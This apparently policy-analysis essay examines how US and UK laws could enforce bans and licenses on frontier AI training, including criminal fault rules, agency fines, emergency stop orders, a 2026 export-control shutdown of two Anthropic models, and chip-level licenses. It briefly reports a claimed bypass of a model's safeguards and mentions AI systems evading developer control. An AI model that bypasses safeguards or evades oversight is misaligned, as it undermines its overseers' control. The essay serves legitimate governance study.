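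The main exception covers minor offenses against public health and safety. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president over adulterated and mislabeled shipments, without proof that he knew about them. *United States v. Park* (1975) did the same for the president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, after inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. Under this *responsible corporate officer* doctrine, an executive with the power to prevent or correct a violation is guilty for failing to do so, unless that was impossible.

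Park was fined $250. Courts have since allowed short jail terms under the doctrine, including three months each for two egg-company executives whose sentences a federal appeals court upheld in 2016. Congress could probably use the doctrine to create a misdemeanor for the executive in charge of counting a company's compute. If it tried to impose the Sanders-Casar maximum of 20 years the same way, judges would probably read a mental element into the offense or strike it down.

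### The fault rule in the Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) avoids that problem by requiring some fault, though only a little. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the 20-year maximum would apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bill's pauses and prohibitions. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the maximum would apply "in some cases".

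Del Schlangen, who criticized the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, points out that its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Under the usual American definition of recklessness, a prosecutor would only have to prove that someone consciously disregarded a substantial risk of doing what the bill forbids, not that anyone wanted to build superintelligence.

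The bill forbids much more than superintelligence. According to Schlangen, it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and deployment includes use inside the company. Because the ban covers funding, an investor who funded a laboratory after reading its safety report could be as legally exposed as the engineers.

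The precursor clause also makes the definition of superintelligence less important. The sponsors' summary covers systems that match human performance, while Stan describes the introduced text as covering systems that exceed it in most domains or tasks. A jury would struggle to apply either test, but prosecutors would seldom need to prove superintelligence because they could base the charge on a precursor trait instead.

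A recklessness standard also makes a company that tests its models easier to convict than one that doesn't, because the prosecutor must show that someone was aware of the risk. A company that measures how much its models speed up its own research, and records the result, creates the best evidence of what it knew. American courts treat *willful blindness* as knowledge, but only if the accused believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Merely failing to test might not qualify. A licensing agency can avoid this problem by requiring the tests.

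### Is the precursor clause too vague?

The U.S. Constitution does not allow punishment under a criminal law so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or that leaves police and prosecutors to decide for themselves. Schlangen's objection starts from the sponsors' announcement of the bill, in which they said that today's models can hack into computers, another listed trait, and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their account, the leading laboratories' existing systems would be illegal.

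That argument concerns breadth more than vagueness. If current models plainly can automate research, companies have fair notice that the bill covers them. The words "greatly accelerate" pose a harder problem. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research and development. He concedes that people could debate whether a doubling is great enough.

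"Could lead to" is even vaguer, because almost any advance in AI could eventually lead to superintelligence. The phrase would cause few problems if courts treated the six listed traits as exhaustive, but if they treated them as examples, a prosecutor could add others after the fact.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) supports arguments for both the prosecution and the defense. The justices struck down a sentencing clause about crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. But they accepted that a law can require a jury to judge the risk of what somebody actually did. This helps the prosecution because S. 5493 requires a judgment about an actual system. The bill's phrase "could lead to" helps the defense because it also requires a judgment about that system's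 successors, which don't exist yet.

Casar has also talked about a "skinny bill" limited to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a bill would need careful drafting. According to Schlangen, the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in S. 5493, without a definition.

Supporters of a ban can answer the objection in several ways, the simplest of which is to set a numerical limit. The bill already uses one for its pause on advanced AI, and a developer that planned a run of 4 × 10^25 operations could not claim to be confused by a limit of 10^25. A numerical limit brings back the problem that compute is a weak proxy for danger, but that would not help a defendant much in court, because a crude rule is not necessarily vague.

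Congress could also have an agency set the details, such as which research tests count and what score amounts to great acceleration. The Supreme Court has long allowed Congress to punish breaches of an agency's rules, as long as the statute itself makes the breach a crime and sets the penalty. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), the Court allowed the prosecution of men for grazing sheep on a California forest reserve without the permit that the Agriculture Secretary's rules required.

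Finally, a developer could describe a planned training run to an agency, which would rule in advance on whether the ban covered it. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about a shop that sold drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court noted that a business can often clarify an uncertain rule by asking. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials, the Justice Department already gives opinions on proposed deals, and a favorable opinion creates a presumption that the deal is lawful.

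These replies would probably save most of the precursor clause. But an office that writes technical rules, reads developers' plans and tells them whether they may proceed already does most of a licensing agency's work.

### The British draft, clause by clause

ControlAI's draft gives prosecutors two ways to prove its main offense. Under section 7(1)(a), they must prove that the accused intentionally engaged in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of," a superintelligence. Section 7(2) makes this easier to prove by treating any activity designed to materially improve a listed "precursor skill" as facilitation. The listed skills are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, each without meaningful human direction.

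A company might train a model to find security holes autonomously, for customers who want to fix them. On a natural reading, the company intends an activity that the draft classes as facilitating superintelligence, even if it has no interest in building superintelligence. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code is a defense to this charge.

The other route, in section 7(1)(b), is reckless disregard. Section 8 requires a substantial risk that the work could develop or facilitate a superintelligence. It also requires that the accused either failed to give the risk due consideration or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. In *R v G* (2003), about two boys who started a fire behind a shop, the House of Lords held that a person who does not see a risk is not reckless about it. The British draft,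 by contrast, would convict a developer that never thought about the risk. That standard is closer to negligence, and the offense carries life imprisonment, but it removes the advantage a developer could otherwise gain by not testing for the risk.

Two provisions make the prosecutor's case easier to prove. Section 8(2) presumes a substantial risk if the work materially improved a precursor skill. Under section 8(3), breaching the Home Secretary's prescribed precautions is enough to establish reckless disregard if the breach was materially connected with the risk and there is no evidence to the contrary.

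Suppose a company skips a required filter on its training data, and its next model is much better at hacking. Skipping the filter is a separate offense, punishable by a fine, with a defense of reasonable excuse. But the same lapse, combined with the model's test scores, could give a prosecutor most of the evidence needed to prove the offense that carries a life sentence. The company could respond with evidence of other precautions. Under section 8(4), the court must consider these, except to the extent that they were meant to manage a superintelligence's risks after development rather than prevent its development. The court might therefore have to disregard a secure facility for containing a dangerous model.

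A defense lawyer would explore gaps in the draft. Section 13 defines a "material" improvement as one that an expert would consider meaningful, but the definition applies only to that section, and the presumption is in section 8. The wording also doesn't settle whether the accused can rebut the presumption, or how strong the evidence would have to be. New models usually improve on their predecessors at several of these skills, so the presumption would apply to them almost automatically.

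The secrecy of the inspectors' tests could also complicate a prosecution. The developer is not allowed to keep the detailed results, and the Home Secretary may publish only general conclusions that don't reveal the methods. If a prosecutor tried to prove that a model had become better at hacking, the defense would ask to see the test. The prosecutor would then have to disclose it, find a judge willing to restrict access, or rely on other evidence.

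The draft's other serious offenses, deploying or operating a superintelligence and automating AI research, require intent, so recklessness is not enough. Intent may be easiest to prove for automated research, because a laboratory has to choose to hand its research agenda to AI agents.

Individuals face the harshest rule. Section 22 makes people who contribute to someone else's offense guilty of it too, and the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that each of them had a guilty mind. Individuals have a defense if they can show all three of the following: that they did not intend to take part in such activities, that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

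Suppose the Crown has proved the company's guilt, and a data engineer argues that she had no way of knowing what her work was for. The jury thinks it equally likely that she could or could not have known. Under the ordinary criminal burden she would be acquitted. Section 22 appears to make her guilty, with her junior role mattering only at sentencing. British judges might soften the rule. In *R v Lambert* (2001), most of the law lords thought that a similar defense in drug law should require the accused only to raise the issue, and that the prosecution must then disprove the defense. Parliament would do better to write that approach into the bill.

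### Training without a license

An offense that consists only of training above a compute threshold without a license requires far less argument, because nobody has to decide what the model can do or what it might lead to. The prosecutor must show that the defendant conducted the training run, that it passed the threshold, and that the agency had not licensed it. The evidence is the job logs, an expert's calculation of the compute used, and a certificate from the agency's records.

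By analogy with *Staples*, a prosecutor would probably still have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the run reportable, above all its size. That is rarely hard when a run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and someone approved the budget. The prosecutor might not have to prove that the defendant knew the license was missing. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the Supreme Court did not require proof that the defendant knew his hand grenades were unregistered, reasoning that nobody would be surprised to learn that having them is regulated. The same reasoning might apply to frontier training, which is less obviously dangerous than a grenade but is also not something people do casually.

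If a statute doesn't specify a mental element, judges have to decide whether to require one. In the U.S. Senate text of Hawley's bill, the clause that sets the minimum daily fine doesn't mention fault or classify the fine as civil or criminal. A court that read it as a criminal fine might well add a knowledge requirement. If the fine were civil, the government would have a better argument that it need not prove knowledge.

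The bare offense works best against someone who never applied for a license, since they can hardly claim to have misread it. A licensee that has permission for one run and uses it to cover another can raise the *Ruan* argument that it believed the second run was authorized, and a jury may agree. The agency can fine or suspend a licensee without showing what it believed, so prosecutors can leave honest disagreements about license terms to the agency.

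### What a company knows

The discussion so far assumes that somebody at the company had the required mental state, but in a large laboratory perhaps nobody did. Suppose a license allows a total of 10^26 operations. The pretraining team logs 7 × 10^25, and the reinforcement learning team logs 4 × 10^25. Together they have used 1.1 × 10^26, but each team knows its own number and thinks it is well under the limit, and nobody has added the two.

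In American federal law, a company is generally guilty if an employee, even a junior one, commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. That rule helps prosecutors when one manager knew everything, but not when the knowledge was spread across teams. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew. Under that approach, the AI company would be treated as knowing both numbers.

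Other courts have been more cautious. In a 2010 civil fraud case against the contractor SAIC, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the idea that a company can have a guilty state of mind made up of pieces of innocent knowledge held by different employees. Even under the more generous approach, combining those pieces proves only that the company had the facts. It is hard to say that anyone disregarded a risk if no one saw it. A prosecutor would therefore look for an email in which someone asked whether the two runs counted together, or for a decision to keep the teams from sharing information.

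English law traditionally requires a prosecutor to prove a guilty mind in someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind", which is easier in a small firm than a large one. In 2023 Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes to cover senior managers. ControlAI's draft has no rule of its own for attributing a guilty mind to a company, and it uses its definition of senior decision-makers only for sentencing.

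AI agents could make the problem worse. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) argues that groups of AI agents can also create the "many hands" problem, in which a company causes harm but no one person is clearly responsible. The law does not recognize an AI agent as having a guilty mind, so if an agent that manages a cluster restarts a job and carries it past the threshold overnight, the prosecutor has to find a person who should have been watching.

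Krook proposes strict liability offenses for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risk. Strict liability could work here too for fines on companies, but American judges would probably resist using it to impose long prison terms, for the reasons that limit *Park*.

Licensing offers a more practical fix because the agency can require someone at the company to know how much compute it has used before any violation occurs. The agency can make a named executive add up all the compute each week and sign the total. An executive who signs without checking is an identifiable person who took the risk, and deliberately signing a false total is itself a federal crime. The agency can also send a written warning, after which the company will find it hard to plead ignorance. A legislature could attach the same duty to a ban, but it would need an official to receive the signed totals.

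### Eighty percent sure

Suppose a company went over its limit after an engineer warned a manager, who says she read the warning as a joke. The decision-maker has seen the messages, heard the manager's testimony, and is 80% sure that she understood the risk and ignored it.

If the evidence makes it 80% likely that a company and its manager were reckless, the government wins a civil case, because it has to show only that recklessness is more likely than not. In a criminal case, the company and the manager are acquitted. Courts refuse to turn "beyond reasonable doubt" into a percentage, but a one-in-five chance that the accused is innocent is surely a reasonable doubt.

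In 100 cases with evidence of this strength, the civil rule would penalize all 100 companies, about 20 of them wrongly. The criminal rule would convict none, and about 80 reckless companies would escape. Most people accept the second outcome when the penalty is 20 years in prison, because wrongly imprisoning someone is much worse than wrongly fining a company. A limit enforced only through criminal courts will therefore let through many violations that an agency could have acted on.

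Vague elements widen the gap. Suppose a jury is 93% sure that a model has a forbidden trait, 93% sure that the trait came from the charged run, and 93% sure that the manager was reckless. If those judgments are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 80%. For a bare licensing offense, the size of the run and the missing license might each be 99% certain, for a combined figure of 98%. Jurors don't multiply probabilities, and judges tell them to consider each element separately, but each additional element still gives them another possible reason for doubt.

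### Who decides on a fine

Until recently, an American legislator could have given the civil case to the agency too, with the agency's own judge hearing the evidence and its leadership imposing the fine. The Supreme Court restricted that arrangement in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission had penalized a man for securities fraud in its own proceedings. The Court held that he had a right to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, which preserves jury trials in the kinds of civil case that common-law courts used to hear. As the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains, the most important factor was the remedy, because civil penalties are meant to punish. The close resemblance between securities fraud and common-law fraud confirmed the result.

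On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in *FCC v. AT&T*. The FCC had ordered T-Mobile to pay about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million for failing to protect customers' location data. The companies had argued that *Jarkesy* entitled them to a jury. One federal appeals court had agreed and two had not.

The FCC won at the Supreme Court because its orders to pay fines don't bind anybody. A company that receives one can pay and appeal, and judges then review the law afresh but largely defer to the FCC on the facts. If the company does nothing, the Justice Department has five years to sue and must prove the whole case to a jury, with no deference to the FCC. Until the department wins, the FCC cannot collect, no interest builds up, and the company faces no penalty for refusing to pay. Bloomberg Law's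 *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reports that the justices regarded such orders as mere statements of the FCC's views.

JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026) counts the decision as a victory for regulators. It was one for existing agencies, but it is more of a compromise for someone designing a new agency. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* stresses that the Court relied partly on an explicit statutory right to a jury before anyone could enforce the penalties. An AI law without that guarantee would be harder to defend in court.

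Suppose an AI agency with the FCC's powers orders a licensee to pay $200 million for an unauthorized run. If the licensee refuses, the agency must persuade the Justice Department to sue, and the Justice Department may have other priorities, or the president may want AI companies left alone. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could let agencies bring these suits themselves. An agency would then no longer need the Justice Department, but the case could still go before a jury. Refusals may also become more common now that the Court has made clear that companies can refuse to pay.

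Some AI penalties might fall outside *Jarkesy*. The Court recognizes an exception for "public rights", a loosely defined category that includes revenue collection, immigration and foreign commerce. It has sometimes applied the exception to modern statutory standards with no common-law equivalent. A rule that a training run must not exceed 10^26 operations has no obvious equivalent, so an agency could argue that it needs no jury. That argument would be weaker for lying in a license application, which is much more like fraud. An agency that wanted to avoid years of litigation would plan for a jury in both cases.

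The FRONTIER Act relies on federal and state attorneys general to sue for civil penalties, rather than on an agency to impose them itself. In Britain, where the Seventh Amendment doesn't apply, Parliament can let officials impose a fine and give the company a right of appeal to a tribunal. ControlAI's draft sets no maximum for its civil penalties on suppliers and provides no route of appeal.

American licensing therefore keeps only part of its procedural advantage. A company that contests a fine can probably insist on a jury, as a criminal defendant can, but the jury need only find the violation more likely than not, and usually doesn't have to find a guilty mind. *Jarkesy* also concerned money, so it may not extend to decisions to refuse, suspend or revoke a license, which are a different kind of remedy. An agency that copied the FCC's model would have to keep fines separate from licensing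 decisions, though, because the FCC may not hold an unpaid, untried penalty against a company in its other proceedings. Under the same rule, an AI agency could not count the disputed $200 million against the licensee when the licensee applied to train its next model, although the agency could presumably still examine the conduct that led to the fine.

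## Stopping a training run before it finishes

A cluster of 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second has a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10^19, it passes 10^25 total operations after about three days and 10^26 after about 29 days. With a million chips at the same utilization, these times fall to about seven hours and three days.

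Enforcers have less time than the full length of a run, because they rarely learn of an illegal run on its first day. Developers save copies of the unfinished model, called *checkpoints*, during training. A checkpoint saved a few days before the end may be nearly as capable as the finished model, so an order that arrives after that prevents little. But checkpoints also make a mistaken order easier to undo, since the developer can restart from the latest one and has lost only time.

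### Permission and hold points

Requiring permission before the run avoids this race, at least with developers that obey the law. An agency can also approve a run in stages. Nuclear regulators use *hold points*, stages that a project may not pass without their consent. The French regulator kept the ITER fusion project waiting at one in 2022. An AI license could set a hold point every 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which the cluster above would reach about once a week. The developer would save a checkpoint, test it, send the agency the results and wait. If three reviews took two days each, a 29-day run would take 35 days, and the chips could do other work during the reviews.

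At a hold point, a training run stops unless an official allows it to continue, whereas without a hold point it continues unless an official issues an emergency order. This difference matters for an agency with few engineers, although a slow agency using hold points could delay harmless runs for months.

The license can also include conditions that apply without an official's decision, such as a requirement to stop training if a checkpoint scores above a set threshold on a hacking test. A developer that kept training would be violating a specific condition, which is much easier to prove than that the training run was dangerous.

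### The usual rule is notice first

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an American agency normally can't withdraw a license until it has given the licensee written notice of the facts and a chance to comply. The act makes exceptions for willful violations and for cases in which public health, interest or safety requires faster action. A 30-day notice period would outlast the 10^26 run above, so an AI agency would have to rely on these exceptions to stop it.

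Another clause of the same act could prevent a regulator from stopping a run by letting its license expire. If a licensee applies in time to renew a license for a continuing activity, the old license stays in force until the agency decides. Suppose an agency issues 30-day training licenses and plans to let one lapse if the test results are bad. The developer could extend the license just by applying for another. Licensing a fixed number of operations instead of a period would weaken the developer's claim to an extension, and Congress could exempt AI licenses from the rule.

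The Constitution allows a suspension before a hearing, as long as a prompt hearing follows. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court accepted that they could suspend him before a hearing, but it still ruled for him because state law did not require a hearing before the suspension ended. A two-week halt to a training run would raise the same problem.

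### How three agencies act at once

Three federal agencies already have powers to act immediately, and each offers a model for AI.

| Order | Trigger | Hearing rights | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC): immediately effective order | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation was willful | Licensee can demand a hearing afterwards, usually within 20 or 30 days, and can separately challenge the immediate effect | Until the NRC lifts it or a hearing overturns it |
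| Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA): immediate suspension order | Imminent danger to public health or safety | Licensee has 30 days to request a hearing, and can ask a federal court to dissolve the order | Until the case ends, including court review |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls: temporary denial order | Needed in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation | No hearing beforehand; on appeal, an administrative law judge has 10 working days to make a recommendation and the under secretary then has five to decide | Up to 180 days, renewable |

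The NRC needs the least proof of danger. A licensee that challenges the immediate effect of an order has to show that the order rests on suspicion, unfounded allegations or error instead of adequate evidence. The plant stays shut while the parties argue.

The DEA must meet a harder test to suspend a registration immediately, a power it seldom used in the mid-2010s. It must show "imminent danger", which Congress defined in 2016 as a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse. An AI agency would struggle to show anything comparable about a half-trained model that nobody outside the company has used. But the DEA's power to seal a suspended registrant's drugs is worth copying. An AI agency could similarly have the developer encrypt its checkpoints with a key that the agency keeps.

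The BIS trigger suits a compute limit best because officials have to show that a violation is imminent but need not show that it will hurt anybody. A job log recording 9 × 10^25 operations and rising is good evidence that a run will soon pass 10^26. A denial order also bars other companies from supplying the named firm with controlled goods. In 2018, a longer-term denial order halted most of the business of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. However, cutting off deliveries doesn't stop a developer from using chips it has already installed.

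### What prosecutors can do before a conviction

Prosecutors can bring charges before a training run passes the limit. The general federal conspiracy statute applies once two people have agreed to commit a federal offense and one of them has taken a step toward it, such as ordering the chips. Federal law has no general offense of attempt, so an AI statute would have to criminalize attempts itself, as the Sanders-Casar bill does. Because attempt normally requires intent, prosecutors may be unable to charge a reckless developer during a run, even if they could convict the same developer after it.

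The scheduling software keeps a training run going after its operators are arrested, so investigators also need control of the machines. A judge who finds probable cause can issue a warrant to seize property that someone is using, or intends to use, to commit a crime, even if nobody has been charged. Removing 100,000 chips from a building would be impractical, but agents could take over the scheduling software, end the job and secure the checkpoints. In a shared data center, they would have to do this without shutting down other customers, some of which may be hospitals.

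A court can also order the developer to stop. In urgent cases a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. It lasts 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14 for good cause. After that the government needs a preliminary injunction. To get one, it ordinarily has to show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. A developer that disobeys is in contempt, and the judge can fine or jail people until they comply. Courts are wary of using injunctions to stop crimes unless a statute authorizes it, so a ban should expressly authorize injunctions.

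Arrests, seizures and court orders can stop a run before anyone is convicted. They require a judge's cooperation and usually evidence from inside the company, but they may be the government's only options when the developer has no license to suspend.

### Destroying the weights

Prison sentences and dissolution come after conviction. So does the most distinctive remedy in ControlAI's British draft, the forfeiture and destruction of the model weights. Section 17 extends this remedy to partly trained models, research records and every backup or derivative, and the court may exempt only what investigators need.

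A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A court can destroy the copies it knows about, but it can't easily establish that no others exist. By the time of a verdict, the developer may have had a year or more to make copies.

The clause covers only items used in or produced by the development of "an ASI system", meaning a superintelligence. A developer convicted of *facilitating* superintelligence by making a model better at hacking could argue that the model was never part of developing one, and that the court therefore has no power to destroy it. The draft also has no exception for innocent owners, so a cloud company could lose chips it had rented to the offender, though human rights law might protect it.

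The draft provides three kinds of order for use until then. A *suspension notice* can make a person stop an activity if the Home Secretary reasonably believes that they have broken the act, or are likely to, and that continuing creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. A *preservation notice* forbids the person from deleting or altering evidence. The Home Secretary can also issue an *emergency direction*, even if nobody has broken the act, when an AI system's ability in an area such as hacking is approaching a level that threatens national security. It lasts up to six months, and the Home Secretary must lay a statement of reasons before Parliament to renew it.

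The draft sets no maximum length for suspension notices, even though they are the more routine of the two stop powers. It provides no hearing or appeal for either power, so a developer would have to ask the High Court for judicial review. Neither power clearly covers a data center that only hosts someone else's run. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a separate proposal that would cover such data centers. It would amend a cybersecurity bill to let ministers order data centers to shut down in an emergency, as a last resort.

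### Eighteen days in June

The clearest example of an American government forcing frontier models offline involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which has strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version with safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from accessing those abilities. The case did not involve an AI statute.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it now needs an export license. Anthropic needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the department threatened prosecution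 in the letter. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what led to this, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public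 models could also do. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

On June 26 the Commerce Department let selected organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Anthropic had also trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane points out that the department's letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

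### Was the order legal?

The Commerce Department relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other requires a license where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries. The letter cited that risk and named China and Russia, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But the order covered foreigners from every country, including allies.

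A larger question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions are still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

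The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet showing the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government, thinks an answer that helps somebody build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology, though a ban on all foreign access would then depend on how badly Anthropic's filters worked. A customer sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

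Overall, the critics make the stronger case on remote access. The order was easier to justify for any foreign employees who could handle the weights directly.

Secrecy made the order harder to challenge. Officials didn't publish the letter, which became public when Bloomberg published it four days later. On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) what evidence the department had, whether it had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. These questions cover most of what a licensing statute would have settled in advance. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. S&P Global (2026) also quotes him saying that companies now know BIS has "tools at our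 disposal" if they stay out of the administration's voluntary process for reviewing models.

Many people suspected a political motive for the June order. In February, after a contract dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. A cybersecurity researcher told critics that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is hostile to the administration but accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. The government disclosed too little for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

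The order was fast, but it was poorly suited to stopping a training run because it restricted access to two finished models. Anthropic could have kept training with its American staff, and a similar order would barely have affected an outside developer with no foreign employees or customers.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representative Obernolte, one of the four who signed the June 18 letter, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House in July. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as helping with a weapon,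 carrying out a cyberattack or evading the developer's control.

The Secretary would start by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too close to wait. The order would take effect as soon as officials served it. It would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer break it, which might include a cloud company.

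The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 more to hold it and decide. The government would have to show "adequate evidence", the same phrase as in the NRC's rules. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days or seven days after the decision, whichever came first. A final order, with written findings, would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making new findings.

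These deadlines are tight. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, only five days remain to issue a final order. The Secretary can issue one only while the provisional order is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A department that missed the deadline could lose its power over the run until the facts changed.

Developers have reason to worry too. No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A 45-day halt is longer than the 29-day run itself. The Secretary would choose the hearing officer, and a person who willfully broke an order could face 10 years in prison.

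The bill also awkwardly defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On day 20, the cluster described above has performed about 7 × 10^25, so the developer could argue that the unfinished model isn't yet a frontier model and that the Secretary has no power over it. A court would probably reject this argument, because the bill treats a company as a frontier developer once it begins such a run. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "or is being trained".

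Section 8 does not enforce a compute limit. A developer could exceed any number of operations, and the Secretary could do nothing without evidence of imminent catastrophe.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision looks like a response to the June letter, but it might not have prevented that letter. The letter's stated reason was diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future administration could give the same reason.

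### Amodei's proposal

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to be able to block the *deployment* of models that outside assessment had found too dangerous, as Rozenshtein notes. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, extends this proposal to training. His proposed legislation would let the government block risky training runs, require risk assessments and outside testing, and put evaluators inside the laboratories. He opposes a general pause.

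He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Like a hold point, the wait begins automatically, so nobody has to prove an emergency while a run is under way. Evaluators inside the company would also help officials find out about problems sooner. But neither measure would cover an outsider, and a company could dispute which models count as much stronger.

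*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) says that Democratic leaders support legislation on AI risks but may face resistance from the White House.

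### Licenses inside the chips

A chip that needs a renewable license to run could be limited without anyone obeying an order or physically reaching the machines, whereas all the tools so far depend on one or the other. The manufacturer would build a regulator's public key, a unique identifying number and a tamper-resistant counter into each chip. The regulator would use its matching private key to sign a message allowing that chip a certain number of operations. The chip would check the signature, count down as it worked, and stop or slow sharply at zero. The regulator would revoke a license by not signing the next one, and the chip would not need an internet connection.

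The size of each allowance determines how quickly revocation works. In a week, the 100,000-chip cluster performs about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, so weekly licenses would let a run pass 10^25 before the first renewal. To cap the overshoot at 10^24 operations, the regulator would have to renew licenses about every seven hours. Frequent renewals are easy to automate, but with them a fault at the regulator's office could stop data centers across the country within a day.

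Chip licenses have other limits. Chips already in use lack the necessary hardware, and a determined state might defeat the counter or steal the signing key. A basic version counts all operations, whatever their purpose, so cutting off a training run would also cut off customers served by the same chips. If an AI license stays in force while a renewal application is pending, a regulator that shuts down the chips by refusing to sign new chip licenses may be breaking the law.

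### The cost of a wrongful stop

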